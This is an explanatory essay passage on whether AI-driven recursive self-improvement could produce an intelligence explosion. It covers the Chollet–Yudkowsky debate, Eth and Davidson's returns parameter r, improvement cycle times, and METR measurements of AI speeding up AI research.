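In 2017 François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, argued against Good in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that intelligence is always skill at a particular range of problems, so there is no general quantity for a machine to keep increasing. He added that most of what people can do depends on their surroundings, including language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

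Chollet also argued from the history of science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but Chollet judged that science has progressed at a roughly steady pace. New discoveries get harder to find, and larger groups of researchers are harder to coordinate. He expected AI progress to follow the same pattern.

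Yudkowsky responded within weeks in *A Reply to François Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that the theorems have little bearing on the real, orderly world, where one learner can be better than another at nearly everything that matters. People do well at many tasks their ancestors never faced, such as flying aircraft. This reply seems right, and it agrees with what Goldblum and colleagues found when they compressed real datasets. On the history of science, Yudkowsky repeated his answer from 2008 that scientists' brains stayed the same throughout, so the record doesn't show what happens when the researcher improves too.

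Another problem with the claim that science makes steady progress is that it depends on the scale of measurement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess ratings as an example. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate, but every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. The same progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously correct.

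If Chollet and Goetz measured ability on the right scale, there would be no hope of an intelligence explosion. Suppose ability goes up by one unit each time total effort doubles. Going from 10 units to 20 then takes about a thousand times as much effort, and going from 20 to 40 takes a further million times as much. Good's argument, however, requires measuring ability by how much faster an improved machine can do the next piece of research.

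### Doublings of effort and doublings of quality

Eth and Davidson (2025) use a scale of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study from the research group Forethought. They imagine that AI systems can do all AI research, while the stock of computers stays fixed. Software quality has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much research, either by running twice as many copies of the AI or because each copy is more capable.

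In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas are gone, and the outcome depends on how many more. The table compares a case in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one in which it takes one and a half times as many.

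| Round | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. When the papers triple, the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. When they rise by half, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each round is shorter than the last. Any number of rounds then takes less than eight months in total.

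Eth and Davidson describe the difference with a single number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done. One doubling of quality then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each round takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as large a workforce does it, so

length of a round ÷ length of the previous round = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

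If r is 1, the rounds take equally long and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rounds get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. With r = 0.7 and a first round of one month, the first five rounds last about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, they last about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, for a total of 74 days instead of 300. Under the formula, infinitely many more rounds would then take place in the next eight days.

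Nobody expects the last part to happen, because physical limits on what a fixed set of computers can do must eventually bring r down to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability, so they think a great deal could change first. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1, since even the slow case multiplies software quality by 32 in ten months.

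### Estimates of r

People have been improving software for decades, so one can estimate r by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast research grew. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates. Every row of this table except the last comes from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
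| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold (SAT) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the field most like current AI, but even there plausible values of r range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate of 4 is rough. It comes from dividing the median algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, about 28%, by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States, about 7%. Eth and Davidson then allow for improvements that measures of training efficiency miss, such as better prompts and new abilities. They think each kind could double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

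Most of the estimates of r are above 1, but the margin is small in the fields closest to AI, and adjusting for what the data leave out is a matter of judgement. A more basic problem is that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power, which grew throughout the period and let them run more and larger experiments. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew equally fast and contributed equally to progress, holding computing power fixed would halve r. A value of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion, while a value of 4 would fall to 2 and still imply an explosion.

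Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on methods that need little computing. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these savings may disappear if useful experiments require models nearly as large as the best ones. The methods that need little computing may also run out early, as they seemed to in the self-rewriting programs that changed only the code around a language model.

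Their model also starts with a very large AI workforce. The computers that train a leading AI model can then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect this number to rise to millions. However, the first AI systems to match expert researchers may take thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people.

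### How long each cycle takes

In the formula for r, every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. If A is software quality and R is the total research so far, then A grows like R^r, while R grows at a speed proportional to A. Combining the two gives

speed of improvement = constant × A^(2 − 1/r).

When r is above 1, the exponent is too, and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that real improvements come in steps. An AI finds a better training method, someone trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model do better research. The paper calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", after a similar quantity in the study of population growth.

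If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so quality can't become infinite by any date, however large r is. The curve can become vertical only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continued forever, take two years in total. Cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued forever, also shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they never produce a vertical curve.

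Progress can be fast even if cycles have a minimum length. Repeating the calculation for r = 3, with every cycle lasting a month, gives a quality of 2 times its starting value after one month, 5.6 times after two, 34 times after three and about 1,800 times after four. Quality never becomes infinite, but in practice the difference would hardly matter.

The paper describes another path as more plausible. In it, each cycle improves quality by the same percentage, and automation shortens the cycles until they reach some minimum length. If each cycle adds 10%, quality rises 10% a year with yearly cycles but more than triples in a year with monthly cycles. Growth accelerates while the cycles shorten, then becomes exponential again at the higher rate, and levels off as the system approaches some limit. A self-modifying learner could accelerate in this way without ever approaching an infinite explosion.

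The length of an improvement cycle varies widely. Rewriting the instructions around a model can take seconds, developing a better method for training large models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system, so the paper predicts that they will run out of improvements quickly unless the slower cycles also continue. It recommends that AI companies report how long their main cycles take. It warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns and cycle times change later.

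### Measurements from late 2026

The nonprofit METR tests how well AI systems can do the work of AI research. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers are easy to check.

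The trend holds up well under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. AI found tasks that take people two minutes almost as difficult as tasks that take them thirty, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The best models passed that easier range some time ago, so it doesn't explain their recent gains.

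Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too, though. METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

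Models' horizons on work inside AI companies are also shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the in-house horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the extrapolated ones by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, so the gap has been widening.

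According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A system trained this way could carry out a research plan very quickly and still be poor at deciding which plan to follow.

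### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A model can make researchers faster without replacing them. METR examined this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

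This is the most direct evidence so far that the kind of feedback loop Good described has begun, though people are still part of it. It surprised some experts. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

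A doubled speed is also compatible with almost any value of r. If AI makes research twice as fast and the effect then stays constant, progress is quicker but doesn't keep accelerating. Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort, by AI and people, went into each successive improvement. Even a constant speed-up could matter a great deal. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the progress curve.

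Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts, and he puts the speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress. If the trend continues, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on AI research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. These forecasts rest largely on data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent support for METR's estimate.

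Current models don't seem to have reached that stage. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain.

### Improvement without a good check

The research literature also gives reasons for caution. Nearly all of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed in July 2026 describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. Very few of the systems change their own standard of success, which open-ended self-improvement would involve. Chen and colleagues rank standards by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. The systems that improved the most usually had the most reliable standards.

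At the bottom of that scale, the results are often negative. One influential study they cite found that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In another, nine models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology, but did much less for faithfulness to the original. They also moved the text towards the revising model's preferred wording instead of correcting the draft's errors.

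Chen and colleagues see choosing a research direction as the main task that still needs people. They divide it into checking whether an idea has worked, which stronger tests can help with, and deciding which ideas to test, which proof checkers can't help with. They also warn that the survey may miss the most advanced systems, because companies decide what to publish about their internal work. A few results in the METR assessment may already be more advanced than anything in the published papers.

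### What better rules can speed up

A self-modifying learner that replaced its tables with compact rules would have an advantage in some parts of AI research and very little in others. It could benefit most where the problem contains everything needed to check an answer, as in proving a theorem, designing an algorithm or making code run faster. A new rule is very easy to copy, so every later system could use it on every problem of the same kind. In these areas, gains could come as quickly as the learner can generate and test ideas.

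Experiments are different, because researchers have to wait for the results. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 for thinking and programming, 30 for training experimental models and 10 for collecting new data. If better rules make the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 46 days. Even if that work takes no time, the project takes 40 days, so speeding it up alone can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. Eth and Davidson's reply applies here too, since better software could also shorten the training. If thinking and programming are ten times as fast and training takes half as long, the project takes 31 days. But the remaining days become harder to save, and no program can speed up some experiments, such as those that track how people use a product over several months.

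Better rules can also reduce the number of experiments. By the Occam bound, a learner that searches among 1,000-bit rules needs about 70,000 random examples for an error of at most 1%. If a better language shortens the rule to 500 bits, about 35,000 are enough. When every example is a day-long experiment and a laboratory can run 100 at a time, this cuts the work from 700 days to 350. A program that chooses its experiments well would still need some, but it might need far fewer, as Zenil and colleagues' program did when it queried the bits whose values were most uncertain.

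Self-modification helps least with facts that follow no rule. A program can read faster or remember better where to look, but it still needs at least one observation for each unrelated fact. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists missing data among the limits that could stop an explosion, especially for knowledge that people rarely write down. The large stock of knowledge that Hanson describes would therefore still grow only as fast as the program could make observations, even if Yudkowsky was right about the methods for using it.

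Computing power is also limited. A better program can do more with the same chips, but making more chips takes factories, electricity and years of work. Nobody outside the leading companies knows which of these limits will matter most. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other parts.
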